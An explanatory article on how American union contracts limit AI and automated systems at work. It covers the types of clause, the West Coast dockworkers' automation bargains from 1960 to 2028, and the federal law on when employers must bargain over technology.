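# Union contracts as limits on what AI and automated systems may do at work

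## How a union contract can limit what a machine may do

A collective bargaining agreement, or union contract, is a binding agreement between a union and one or more employers on pay and working conditions for a fixed term. American unions have used these contracts to bargain over machinery since at least the 1940s and over artificial intelligence since 2023. Screenwriters, actors, nurses, journalists and dockworkers, among others, now have contracts that specify which tasks need a person, which systems the employer may not use, and whom the employer must tell before installing a system.

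Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) ranks these contracts among the strongest protections American workers have against AI, since Congress has not stepped in. It also reports that nearly 90% of the US workforce, or about 130 million people, has no union representation. How well the contracts protect the workers they do cover often depends on a few words. A clause may limit what a machine can do, or it may only set how much an employer must pay to replace people with it.

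### Making, enforcing and renewing a contract

A union negotiates for a bargaining unit, the group of jobs the contract covers. Union and employer negotiators trade proposals until both sides accept a draft. In most unions, the members then vote to ratify it or send it back. If talks fail, the union's main way to pressure the employer is to strike. In some public services, where the law forbids strikes, an arbitrator sets the terms instead, which is called interest arbitration.

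How a union bargains seems to matter for whether its contract covers technology. For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025. Members whose unions had prepared to strike in the last round of bargaining were about seven percentage points more likely to report a contract clause on automated management or surveillance. So were members whose unions had invited them into bargaining sessions. Both are correlations, and Hertel-Fernandez does not claim that either tactic won the clause.

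After ratification, the employer cannot withdraw a term on its own. If a worker or union official thinks the employer has broken one, the union files a grievance, and the two sides try to settle it in a series of meetings. If they can't, it goes to grievance arbitration, a private hearing in which a neutral arbitrator decides whether the employer broke the contract and, if so, orders a remedy, such as back pay or compliance. *It's in Your Contract*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union with members in telecoms and media, describes a binding agreement as one "backed by our power to grieve, arbitrate, and enforce". The union can use that power only if someone notices the breach, which is hard when the breach is a software setting. The arbitrator also works from the text of the contract, and most contracts contain a management-rights clause, which reserves listed decisions,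 often including those about technology, to the employer. Where a contract has little language on AI, that clause tends to leave the decision to the employer.

Contracts commonly run about three to five years. The parties then bargain again, and a union may have to give up something else to keep its AI language. During the talks, an employer's duty to bargain under US law requires it to keep many of the old terms in place.

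A promise in a union contract binds management more firmly than the same promise in a company policy, which management can usually rewrite whenever it likes and which no outsider enforces. A statute covers everyone within its terms, union member or not, and lasts until it is repealed or struck down, but legislatures rarely write rules for one program in one plant, as a contract can. Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation that promotes bargaining over AI, argues in WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) that regulation "moves slowly and enforcement is even slower", while unions can act fast at the local level. That is true mainly of unions that already have a contract. A new union takes 463 days on average to ratify its first contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026).

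### Four degrees of autonomy

A contract clause can limit how much a machine does before a person has to act. For example, a delivery depot could use route-planning software at four degrees of autonomy. At the lowest, the software is a tool that the dispatcher opens when she wants a suggestion, and she otherwise plans the routes herself. At the second, the software drafts every route, but no van leaves until she approves its route. At the third, the software sends routes straight to the drivers' phones, while the dispatcher monitors it on a screen and can step in. At the highest, there is no dispatcher, and the software acts with nobody involved.

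The step from approval to monitoring is easy to miss and probably matters most. A system that needs approval waits for a person to agree, while a monitored system acts unless someone intervenes. Approval can also weaken without any change to the software. A dispatcher can check forty routes a day, but if she is given four thousand, she can only click to approve them without checking.

The degree applies to a task, not a machine, so one product can operate at several degrees in the same building. The higher degrees are not unusual. In a 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers, Hertel-Fernandez found that 40% received their schedules or tasks at least partly from automated systems. The figure does not measure how many of those schedules a supervisor looked at first.

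### Six kinds of clause

The largest American collection of contract language on technology is *Negotiating Tech* (2025), an inventory of provisions from more than 175 agreements by Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center. *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, by Kresge, Rader and colleagues, reprints many of these provisions for college unions. The other large source is the database of WageIndicator, a foundation that publishes labour information in many countries. The clauses in Kresge's inventory and the WageIndicator database fall into roughly six kinds, and a single contract may combine several.

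A notice-and-bargain clause requires the employer to tell the union about a new system, and negotiate over it, before using it. One contract of the Teamsters, a union with many drivers and warehouse workers, requires the employer to "give advance notice to the Union when a major technology change is being ...". The union may then suggest alternatives and ask for a seat on the design committee, but it has no right to negotiate. Stronger clauses set a notice period. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) reports that hotel workers at Marriott won 165 days' notice. Notice gives the union time, which is useful only to the extent that the union can act on it. The requirement applies at all four degrees of autonomy but does not limit how much autonomy a system may have.

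A human-role guarantee limits a machine's autonomy by requiring that a person perform, approve or control a given task. *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, a study by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues that draws on the WageIndicator database, describes a 2020 agreement between Royal Mail and Britain's Communication Workers Union. The agreement's technology terms keep human decision-making central to the company's operations. That should rule out operational decisions made with nobody involved. It is much less clear whether it also rules out decisions that a manager merely monitors, since "central" does not specify which decisions need a person or how much thought the person must give them. Some older American contracts instead set a minimum number of workers to operate a piece of equipment, usually on safety grounds. Anyone can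 check compliance with these crewing rules by counting the workers, but the rules prohibit only unattended operation and still let a machine act while a person watches.

Other clauses ban a class of system. The contract for professional basketball players in the United States does this for wearables, the body-worn sensors that track movement and health: "Use of any wearable that is not among the Approved Wearables is prohibited." A joint committee approves devices after checking that they are safe and measure what they should. The ban depends only on the type of device, so it applies at every degree of autonomy, no matter who supervises the device. It is also more durable than most bans, which list what the employer may not use and can therefore miss a new product. Here every new product is forbidden until the committee approves it. A union can also ban only one degree of autonomy, as dockworkers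 on the East and Gulf Coasts have done with port machinery that needs no human involvement.

Some union contracts leave the decision to the individual worker by requiring that worker's consent. A Communications Workers contract forbids the employer to use generative AI "to simulate a specific named employee's voice for broadcast, without written approval" from that employee. Once the employee signs, the clause does not limit how autonomously the system may operate, so the copied voice could read the news with nobody in the building. The clause also doesn't cover an artificial voice modelled on no one in particular. Consent protects workers less when they have to give it to get hired. A contract of IATSE, the union of film and stage crews, addresses this by barring employers from making consent to a scan of a worker's face or voice a condition of employment.

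The powers of a joint committee of union and employer representatives determine how far, if at all, it can limit a machine's autonomy. Air traffic controllers have a strong committee of this kind for a system called the Spacing Efficiency Tool. This joint workgroup oversees the tool's development, testing and deployment, and its members make decisions about them together. Many other committees in the inventory can only make recommendations, which management can reject.

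Lastly, a job-security clause protects jobs, hours or pay when an employer introduces a system, without limiting the system itself. In another Communications Workers contract, the company pays for two full-time staff, one chosen by each side, who "develop methods to efficiently place surplus employees in job vacancies". The clause does not prevent employees from becoming surplus, and it does not address any of the four degrees.

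### Why job security can leave autonomy unlimited

Stronger job guarantees have the same gap. Kresge describes a food-processing company that promised no layoffs and protected the wages of workers displaced by new technology while it relocated and upgraded a plant in the 1990s. In return, the union accepted flexible work arrangements during the move and temporarily suspended seniority rights in job transfers. This may well have been a good bargain for the workers, but nothing in it required a person to run, approve or watch any machine in the new plant.

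Suppose such a plant employs ten inspectors and installs cameras that reject faulty goods. Under a no-layoff guarantee, the company may let the cameras act without human involvement from the first day, as long as it finds the inspectors other work at the same pay. It need not replace them as they retire, so after some years the guarantee protects no one. The guarantee raises the cost of automating, since the company keeps paying people whose work the cameras do, and that may delay the purchase. Any such delay depends on the price of cameras, which tends to fall.

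A rule that a person must approve every rejection does not by itself protect jobs. An employer with ten inspectors could comply by keeping one at a screen and laying off the other nine. A union that wants to protect both the human role in decisions and the number of jobs has to bargain for both.

### How common each kind is

Hertel-Fernandez notes that no comprehensive data exist on how many American union members are covered by such clauses, and the number cannot be worked out from the two big collections because of how they were compiled.

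Kresge reviewed over 500 contracts and kept the ones with relevant provisions. She presents these as a record of what unions have won, not as model language. She does not count the clauses by type, but her 2020 paper describes roughly how common they were. Advance notice was the most common right unions held over new technology, clauses on layoffs and severance were also common, and outright restrictions on introducing machines were more typical of the mid-twentieth century. Kresge told the journalist Katie Malone that recent provisions often focus on process: notice, information and a formal role in discussions. She also sees more rules for particular systems, and some contracts that require human oversight in decisions on safety or discipline.

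According to WageIndicator's description of its method, its staff have collected the full texts of collective agreements since 2012 and answer a fixed series of questions about each one, which produces over 1,000 variables. WageIndicator's *Identifying Collective Bargaining Practices on AI in the European services sectors* reports that the collection now holds more than 3,000 agreements from 75 countries. For their study of AI, Brunnerová and colleagues analysed 30 European agreements, half of them from Spain, that mention AI or algorithmic management (software that does part of a manager's job).

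| Topic in the agreement | Agreements, out of 30 (November 2023) |
|---|---|
| Training on new AI tools | 22 |
| Employee or union involvement when new technology arrives | 18 |
| Working time and the right to disconnect | 14 |
| Compliance with privacy law | 12 |
| Employee or union involvement in data protection | 11 |
| Monitoring and surveillance of workers | 3 |
| Recruitment, work organisation and assessment | 1 |

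Training and involvement are the most common topics, and neither limits what a system may do. But the coding scheme had no category for guarantees of a human role or for bans, so any such clause would have been counted under "other topics", which covered 14 agreements. The database does contain such clauses. WageIndicator's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Collective Bargaining Agreements* gives examples on human oversight, among other subjects.

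All 30 agreements were in the sample because they mention AI, so they can't be used to estimate how common such agreements are. To find that out, Brunnerová and colleagues surveyed service-sector unions across Europe in 2023. Of 90 responses, 20% reported an agreement that addressed AI, 69% reported none and 11% did not know. The most common reason given for having none was that bargaining on the subject had barely begun. Seven unions said the employer had refused to discuss it. UNI Europa's Birte Dedden told WageIndicator that a second round of collection in 2025 found many more agreements, especially in Spain and Italy, and that the Italian ones often name the system concerned, such as a chatbot in a contact centre.

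The best American numbers come from Hertel-Fernandez's 2025 survey of union members, in which 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Notice was again the most common provision, at 23%, and most of those with any provision reported only one or two. These are members' beliefs about contracts that many have not read, and 42% did not know whether theirs had such a provision. The questions also covered only tools that track workers, not machines that do the work itself, where a human-role guarantee or a job-security clause would matter most. On this evidence, notice and consultation are widespread and hard limits look scarce, though nobody has yet counted hard limits properly.

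### Four questions to put to a clause

Clauses of the same type can differ greatly in force. Four details of the wording affect a clause's force more than its type does.

The Teamsters clause applies to a "major technology change", and an employer could argue that a new feature in software it already owns is not major. AI often arrives this way. In its checklist *Bargaining Strong Collective Agreements for the Digital Age*, the Canadian Union of Public Employees therefore advises its locals to seek a definition of technological change that includes updates.

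Under a union contract, management may decide what a machine can do after hearing the union, or the decision may belong to a committee, the individual worker or an arbitrator. If the contract guarantees a human role, it also matters whether the person in that role has the authority and the time to overrule the machine.

In an ordinary grievance, the employer can usually keep using the system while the case proceeds, and the eventual remedy may only be money. CUPE's checklist proposes that, where a union suspects systemic bias, the employer must stop using the system until an arbitrator clears it.

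Most clauses expire or come up for renegotiation with the contract, though some have an earlier end date of their own. A guarantee for current employees covers fewer people as they leave.

The clause on broadcast voices applies to simulating a specific, named employee's voice on air. The employee decides in writing whether to allow it. The clause sets no penalty, so a dispute would normally go through the contract's general grievance procedure. The protection ends with the contract unless the union wins it again.

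## West Coast docks, from 1960: selling the right to automate

The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) represents dockworkers at 29 ports in California, Oregon and Washington. Since 1960 it has let employers bring in labour-saving machinery, from forklifts to driverless container carriers, in return for payment. The employers bargain together through the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), so one contract covers the whole coast. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts instead won a ban on unattended machinery.

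### The work rules that employers bought out

Before containers, most cargo crossed the docks in sacks, crates and drums. Longshoremen stacked it into loads, a winch lifted each load aboard in a sling, and more men stowed it in the hold by hand. The ILWU, under its president Harry Bridges, had won rules that kept this work well staffed. They limited the size of sling loads, fixed the number of men in a gang, and had longshoremen handle goods again after a trucker had set them down on the dock. In a practice called four-on four-off, half the men in a hold rested while the other half worked. None of these rules banned machines, but an employer saves little by using a forklift if he must still employ the same number of men.

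By the late 1950s the union's leaders expected to lose the rules one by one and preferred to sell them. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022) quotes the union's own account of the decision: "Clearly the time had come to reexamine labor relations". Under the PMA and ILWU's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change their methods of work and "utilize labor-saving devices", and no rule could require them to hire "unnecessary men" any longer.

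An employer introducing a new method had to discuss crew size with the union. If they disagreed, the employer could start with the crew size it wanted while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. Everyone had to keep working as directed in the meantime, unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety.

The union kept a few limits. The agreement banned "speed-up", but only in the sense of an onerous workload on an individual, so higher output from a machine did not count. It also set a minimum gang for general cargo: a winch driver, a hatch tender, two men to handle the slings, four men in the hold and, in some ports, a gang boss. An employer could send a machine into the hold and take men out, as long as four stayed. This older kind of crewing rule guaranteed a human presence, but it covered only cargo that men loaded in slings, most of which would soon move in containers.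 Other operations required only as many men as the job needed.

### A fund for the men already on the list

In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already in the fund. The total of $29 million would be roughly $300 million in today's money. Part of it guaranteed each eligible man a certain number of hours' pay a week if new methods, rather than slow trade, cut his work. The rest paid for benefits, including early retirement. According to Nacht and Henry, employers would lay off none of the current workforce. If machines left too many men on the docks, employers would first offer voluntary retirement, and could then make retirement compulsory, on a higher pension.

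The employers had capped their costs, so if the fund ran short, the benefits shrank in proportion, however much the machines were saving. The union also agreed that the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day as a fine while a local branch defied an arbitrator's ruling or stopped work in breach of the agreement. An employer who broke the agreement faced no fixed penalty, and the union had to pursue the breach through the grievance procedure.

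The guarantee covered "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition", so the protected group could only shrink as its members retired or died. Job security on these docks depends on registration. The union and the employers jointly control a list of registered workers, and the hiring hall offers them jobs first. Casuals, who are not on the list, get the remaining shifts. The 1960 guarantee therefore left out casuals, men with only partial registration and everyone who came later. A man who started in 1962 would work under the new rules and beside the new machines without the wage guarantee.

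### After the containers came

Containers spread along the coast in the 1960s and 1970s, and a crane with a small crew could soon move in minutes cargo that had once taken a gang hours. Trade grew so fast in the first years that the wage guarantee went largely unused. By 1971 the union wanted wider control over container work and better job security. The employers' offer did not satisfy it, and its members struck that summer. The 1960 plan ended around the same time.

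Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director until 1967, finished a book on the plan in 1979. Air Freight News quotes his conclusion that dockworkers accepted the new technology partly "because it made the work easier", and that they suffered only a temporary setback. Fairley had taken part in the negotiations, so he had some stake in their success. He was also judging the outcome for the men who stayed, whom the plan had always favoured over those employers would never need to hire.

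Over the long run, tonnage kept rising while the registered workforce shrank, largely through retirement. Figures in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) to the Los Angeles harbor commissioners imply that the coast had only about 10,000 registered longshore workers in 2002. That number grew by nearly half by 2018, and in Southern California it rose from 4,491 to 7,883. Employers usually measure job growth from 2002, which leaves out the decades when containers eliminated most of the old work.

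### Robots enter the contract

In 2002 the two sides fought over computers, and the ports shut for ten days. The White House obtained a court order to reopen them. The contract that followed let employers replace clipboards with scanners, GPS and software that reads container numbers. Where the new technology did longshore work, employers had to assign that work to longshoremen, on the dock. The union's spokesman, Steve Stallone, had told the Sacramento Bee, "Have all the technology you want," provided that the remaining jobs and any new ones went to ILWU members. Nearly 90% of the members who voted approved the deal.

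Union and employer officials then toured automated terminals in Europe, Australia and Virginia, and in 2008 they added terms on robots to the contract. The Pacific Maritime Association quotes the main clause, Section 1.72, in its 2019 letter. In that clause the union recognised that new technology, including terminals run by robots, "necessarily displaces traditional longshore work and workers", and that robotics "will replace a certain number of equipment operators".

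In exchange, the union got the work of maintaining and repairing the machines, which the contract treats as the "functional equivalent" of the lost jobs. It also got most of the installation and cleaning. The contract exempted a list of terminals where other workers already did the repairs, but maintenance at any terminal that opened after July 1, 2008 went to the ILWU. In a 2010 ruling, John Kagel, the arbitrator whom both sides had appointed for the coast, called the exchange a "quid pro quo" and the maintenance work "a huge gain for the Union". But Section 1.72 set no number of repair jobs and did not require that there be as many as the driving jobs they replaced.

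In 2014 the union asked for more workers on the cranes at TraPac, a terminal in Los Angeles, and Kagel refused. The cranes stacked containers by themselves, and a remote operator helped load them onto trucks and trains. By Kagel's account, the union itself recognised that fully automated equipment had no minimum crew. The TraPac cranes were, strictly speaking, semi-automated, because a person controlled part of the cycle. But they ran robotically at least 70% of the time, and Kagel considered that enough to bring them under the 2008 clause.

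The contract's notice clause requires employers to "make every effort" to discuss any major change in operations with the union in advance. They do not need its agreement, and the same section forbids the union to interfere with their right to use labour-saving devices. That language comes almost word for word from the 1960 agreement.

The union's leaders mostly defended the deal. Robert McEllrath, who led the 2008 talks as ILWU president, said of automation in a 2018 podcast, "We've got to get in it." He urged members to secure the mechanics' jobs and bargain over crews. By 2019, the union's Los Angeles branch was trying to stop a robotic terminal, so the Pacific Maritime Association collected such remarks for its letter.

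### Pier 400, where the union fought its own contract

APM Terminals, owned by the Danish shipping company Maersk, operates Pier 400, the largest terminal in the port of Los Angeles. APM planned to replace the human-driven tractors that carry containers around the yard with automated straddle carriers, tall machines that lift and carry containers between their legs. The contract allowed this. But APM had also applied to the port for a coastal development permit covering about $1.5 million of charging stations, fencing and antennas, and ILWU Local 13 appealed against it.

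The local had weak grounds for its appeal. In its letter on the *Appeal of Level I Coastal Development Permit No. 18-25* (2019), APM Terminals argued that neither the port's plan nor the state's coastal law allowed an appeal based on the effect on jobs, and that the union's contract expressly provided for automation. James McKenna, the PMA's president, called the appeal an "end-run" around the contract. He added that the union had contested crew sizes in arbitration but had never challenged the right to automate.

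In June 2019 the harbor commissioners voted three to two to reject the appeal against APM's permit. Their remarks, reported in FreightWaves' *APM gets Los Angeles port's okay to go ahead on automation plan*, show that the permit had little to do with the real dispute, which was over jobs. Ed Renwick called APM's claim not to know the effect on jobs "preposterous", but voted for the company because the port had issued the permit properly. Jamie Lee, who cast the deciding vote, noted that the permitting process did not require a project to create jobs.

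The city council then overturned the decision. Maersk replied that it did not need a permit, because it had an "undisputed right under its lease and its collective bargaining agreement" to automate, according to FreightWaves' *Los Angeles City Council votes down Maersk's automation plans*. In July the commissioners voted again, with the same result.

Ray Familathe, a former vice president of the international union who became Local 13's president, had told FreightWaves that APM could instead buy the same carriers and have them fitted with cabs so that longshoremen could drive them. This would have been a human-role guarantee, keeping a person in control of each machine while leaving APM free to modernise its equipment. The union had no contractual right to insist on it, because it had accepted in 2008 that robots would replace equipment operators.

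The two sides settled on July 19, after Mayor Eric Garcetti had mediated for months. According to the Port of Los Angeles' *Mayor Garcetti and Councilmember Buscaino Announce Agreement Between ILWU, APMT, and PMA* (2019), the employers would train up to 900 registered longshore workers and mechanics. APM would go ahead with its first phase and put off further automation until at least July 1, 2022, the day the coastwide contract was due to expire. Political pressure had won the union a three-year delay that its contract did not provide, but only for later projects. By August 2024 APM had converted the terminal, and 132 automated carriers were operating there.

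Casuals did much of the threatened work, but the training was for registered workers. According to FreightWaves' *Port of Los Angeles faces choice on its future path*, 150 to 200 people drove yard tractors at Pier 400 at any one time, and many were casuals, most of whom earned less than $10,000 a year there. APM promised not to lay off full-time longshore workers, but it could keep that promise and still offer casuals fewer shifts. Casual work is the usual way onto the register, so a cut in shifts delays or ends some people's chance of a protected job.

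### Rival counts of the jobs

The union and the employers have each paid for a study of how much work automation has removed. The ILWU's longshore division funded *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns 2022), by the Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research group. The PMA commissioned a study by Nacht and Henry. Both studies examined the first two terminals to automate, TraPac and Long Beach Container Terminal, and used the PMA's own data. Maersk has offered its own figures in reply to claims about Pier 400.

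| Source | Who paid or spoke | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaming and Burns | ILWU | Full-time-equivalent jobs eliminated at the two terminals, 2020 and 2021 | 572 a year |
| Nacht and Henry | PMA | Paid ILWU hours at the two terminals, 2015 to 2021, without mechanics and guards | Up 31.5%, against 13.9% at the area's other terminals |
| S&P Global (2023) | Maersk, citing PMA data | People in Local 13 paid for at least one hour in the year | 7,331 in 2019; 7,550 in 2022 |
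| AJOT's *LA's APM Terminals says upgrades reduce truck waiting times to 35 minutes* | An APM Terminals executive, August 2024 | Longshore workforce at Pier 400, before and after | Down about 30% |

The two studies contradict each other less than their sponsors do. Nacht and Henry report that the number of containers passing through the automated terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose by less than a third, so the labour needed for each container must have fallen by more than a third. Total hours still rose because the terminals handled so much more cargo.

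Whether automation "eliminated" jobs then depends on how much cargo the terminals would have handled with ordinary equipment. If they would have handled just as much, automation removed a great deal of work. Nacht and Henry argue that the port was running out of land and needed automation to grow, in which case some of that work would never have existed. Both assumptions are hard to test. Cargo can also move between neighbouring terminals, so some of the extra hours at an automated terminal may have come from another terminal.

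Both headline figures need some care. Flaming and Burns call their estimate conservative. At 2,000 hours per job, 572 jobs come to about 6% of the 19.5 million hours they give for a typical year in the two ports, which is a large loss for two terminals to cause but not a collapse in dock work. Nacht and Henry treat 2015 as the last year before automated operations, but Kagel had already ruled on TraPac's automated cranes in May 2014, so their baseline may include some automation. They also leave out mechanics, the group whose work the union expected to grow.

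Maersk's headcount is weak evidence about Pier 400 because it covers both ports and counts someone who worked a single shift the same as someone who worked all year. It could easily have risen 3% even if hours at one terminal fell. Denson White, APM's chief commercial officer in Los Angeles, gave better evidence when he told reporters, "if you had a hundred people here before, you have about seventy". His estimate was rough, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss.

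The union's estimates of job losses are higher than those in the study it funded. LAist's *Robots that steal port jobs also fight climate change* reports the union's claim that two-thirds of the longshore jobs at Long Beach Container Terminal have gone. The company would neither confirm nor dispute this. Four people can control all 48 yard cranes there. Before automation, each crane had a driver in its cab.

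Even so, GBH's *Workers at America's busiest ports are fighting the robots* (2022) found that no union dockworker had been laid off. The hiring hall can send a registered worker to another terminal, and a pay guarantee tops up the income of eligible workers who cannot get a full week. Automation seems to have cut the work at each terminal sharply, while growing trade and the guarantee protected registered workers from most of the loss. None of these counts shows how much of the loss fell on casual workers.

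### The terms until July 2028

The current contract took more than a year to negotiate and runs from July 1, 2022 to July 1, 2028. The PMA and ILWU's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* for those years keeps Section 1.72, which accepts robotic terminals. The employer decides whether to automate. It may introduce any labour-saving technology and must discuss a system in advance only if the change is major. An arbitrator can rule on crew size and on who gets the remaining work, but cannot require the employer to keep a person in control of a machine.

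A pay guarantee compensates workers who lose shifts. Nacht and Henry describe it as up to 40 hours' income a week, until retirement, for eligible ILWU members who cannot find full-time work for any reason, including automation. It is broader than the 1960 guarantee, which did not cover work lost to slow trade, but it still depends on registration.

S&P Global reported that the 2023 deal fixed how many mechanics must work at terminals with automated equipment, a kind of term the union had not won before. The 2008 clause had promised the repair work without setting a number. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* lists minimum crew levels at these terminals among the benefits members have received. Southern California locals also wanted larger crews on some equipment at conventional terminals but did not get them. A minimum number of mechanics protects jobs and puts people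 in the building, but the mechanics repair the machines and are not required to approve or supervise anything the machines do.

Employers now pay more for the right to automate, especially for the work that automation creates. The PMA and ILWU's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) raises basic pay from $46.23 an hour to $60.85 over the contract, and the rate has been $58.85 since July 2026. Mechanics' pay rose from 20% to 25% above the basic rate. The maximum pension, for workers with at least 37 years' service, reaches $9,435 a month in July 2027. As in 1960, the agreement funds early retirement. Until June 2027, workers with ten qualifying years can retire at 59½ instead of 62 without a reduced pension. Newcomers with up to 1,000 hours on the docks currently earn $42.40 an hour.

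Such a bargain can last because new machines don't violate it. A ban has to be defined, policed and defended whenever engineers find a way around it, but the ILWU's clauses set no limit on autonomy. Each advance gave the union something more to sell, first in 1960, then in 2002 and 2008. The price was high because a few thousand dockworkers can stop much of the country's trade with Asia, and because growing cargo gave employers the means to pay. Workers without that power might get much less for the same clauses.

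Employers still have the right to use labour-saving devices, sixty years after the 1966 expiry of the agreement that created it. The fund that paid for that right lasted little more than a decade, and the union has had to negotiate new compensation in later contracts. It will have to do so again in 2028, with fewer drivers at the automated terminals and with employers who already treat their right to automate as settled.

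## What US law obliges employers to negotiate, 1964 to 2026

West Coast port employers may automate because the dockworkers' union agreed to it in writing. If a contract doesn't mention machines, federal labour law determines whether the employer must negotiate before installing them. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, since amended, covers most private-sector workers and obliges unionised employers to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or Labor Board), a federal agency, rules on alleged breaches, and the federal courts review its rulings.

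Congress deliberately left the list of subjects open, according to the law review article *Job Security, Managerial Prerogatives, and First National Maintenance*, so the Board and the courts have had to decide what belongs on it. In the *Borg-Warner* case of 1958, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining*, an employer had refused to sign any contract that did not require its workers to vote on its last offer before striking. The Supreme Court ruled that neither side may hold up a contract over a matter outside the statutory phrase. A union may therefore strike for a limit on AI only if AI falls within that phrase, which would make it a mandatory subject. Otherwise, the union may ask for the limit but must drop the demand if the employer refuses to discuss it.

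On a mandatory subject, the employer must give notice, supply relevant information and bargain in good faith, but it does not have to agree. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, or impasse, it may put its final offer into effect, so the union gets time and a chance to seek concessions but cannot veto the change.

### Fibreboard: the same work with cheaper workers

In 1959, the machinists' union representing maintenance workers at Fibreboard Paper Products' plant in Emeryville, California, asked to renegotiate their contract. Four days before the contract expired, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. Labor Board* (1964), the company replied that it would save money by contracting out the maintenance work. Since it had already decided to do so, it saw no point in negotiating a new contract.

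The justices ruled unanimously that the company had to bargain over the decision itself. They reasoned that losing a job to a contractor plainly concerns the conditions of employment, and that many unions and employers already bargained over contracting out. The company had not changed its business or invested any capital. Contractors would do the same work in the same plant, and the company hoped to save on staffing, benefits and overtime, which unions regularly negotiate. The Court upheld an order to bring the maintenance work back in-house and reinstate the workers with back pay.

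Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to limit its scope. In a separate opinion for three justices, he gave examples of decisions that an employer could still make alone even though they might end jobs, including investment in labour-saving machinery. His opinion is not binding law, but employers have relied on it ever since.

### First National Maintenance: closing part of a business

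First National Maintenance supplied cleaning and maintenance staff to commercial customers in New York, including a Brooklyn nursing home called Greenpark. When Greenpark cut the fee it paid, the company began to lose money there, so it cancelled the contract and dismissed the workers. They had voted for a union a few months earlier, and the company refused to bargain with the union over the cancellation.

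In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the company. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion divided management decisions into three groups. Employers need not bargain over decisions that affect jobs only indirectly, such as advertising. They must bargain over decisions that are almost entirely about the employment relationship, such as the order of layoffs. The third, harder group consists of decisions that eliminate jobs but depend on whether a line of business is profitable. For these, the Court required bargaining only if the benefit for labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

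Blackmun saw little benefit in requiring bargaining in this case, because the company's dispute was with Greenpark over a fee the union could not change. Unlike Fibreboard, the company did not replace the workers. Scribner (1982) noted in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* that the ruling ended a long-standing Board policy of requiring bargaining over partial closures. Justice William Brennan, joined in dissent by Justice Thurgood Marshall, objected that the test considered management's interests but not the workers' interest in keeping their jobs.

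The Court expressly left automation undecided. Buying a machine to do existing work resembles Fibreboard because the work continues and someone else's product replaces the workers. It also resembles Stewart's example because the employer is investing capital in a new way of working.

### Dubuque Packing: could the union have changed the decision?

Ten years later the Labor Board wrote a more detailed test for relocations of work, in a case about Dubuque Packing, which had moved its hog slaughtering from Iowa to a new plant in Illinois. Under the test, the Board's lawyers must first show that the employer moved the union's work without a basic change in the nature of its operation. The employer can rebut this, for instance by showing that the work at the new site is significantly different. If the rebuttal fails, the employer must bargain unless it proves either that labour costs played no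 part in the decision or that the union could not have offered enough savings to change it.

The Board designed this test for relocations, so it applies to AI only by analogy. If the Board did extend it to AI, the employer's last defence would be easiest to prove where the software is cheapest and so threatens the most jobs. Suppose a department costs $2.4 million a year in pay and benefits. If software that does the same work costs $2.1 million, the workers could match it by taking a 12.5% cut, so bargaining might change the decision. If the software costs $200,000, they would have to give up more than 90%, and the employer could argue that bargaining over the decision would be futile and so was not required.

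### Bargaining over the effects

An employer that may lawfully make such a decision alone must still bargain over its effects, as First National Maintenance had to. In that bargaining, a union can win severance pay, transfers, retraining, longer health coverage or a right to be rehired if jobs reopen, and can change the order and timing of layoffs. The duty to bargain over effects does not require the employer to keep a person in the process or to reverse its purchase of the automated system.

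The employer must begin these talks early enough for them to matter. Unions usually have little leverage because the employer has already decided, but they gain some if the employer needs departing staff to stay for the changeover. If the employer skips the talks, the Board's standard remedy is back pay for a limited period, with a minimum of two weeks. That costs the employer little compared with the order in *Fibreboard*, which gave people their jobs back.

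### Containers and the right to preserve work

A union may also try to keep work that a new technology is moving elsewhere. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, tried this when containers let companies pack cargo at inland warehouses instead of on the pier. Its contract included Rules on Containers, which applied when someone other than the cargo's owner packed or emptied a container within 50 miles of a port. The shipping line then generally had to have longshoremen do that work at the pier, so they might unpack and repack a container that a warehouse had already filled. A line that broke the rules owed $1,000 per container.

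Trucking and warehouse companies complained to the Labor Board that the rules took away their business. Federal law bars a union from using its members' employer to pressure other companies, and voids contract terms written for that purpose. The courts allow an exception, called work preservation, when a union is trying to keep work its members have traditionally done and their employer has the power to assign it.

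The Board first ruled against the union, reasoning that packing containers at inland warehouses had never been longshore work. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected that approach by five votes to four. It told the Board to look at the work longshoremen did before containers and ask whether the rules were an attempt to preserve as much of it as possible. The Board then approved most of the rules but struck down the others because it found that containers had eliminated the work they covered. In 1985 the Court upheld the rules in full, by six votes to three. It held that bargaining for work can be lawful even when an innovation has made that work unnecessary. Harm to the warehouses did not make the rules unlawful, so long as the union's aim was to protect its own members' jobs.

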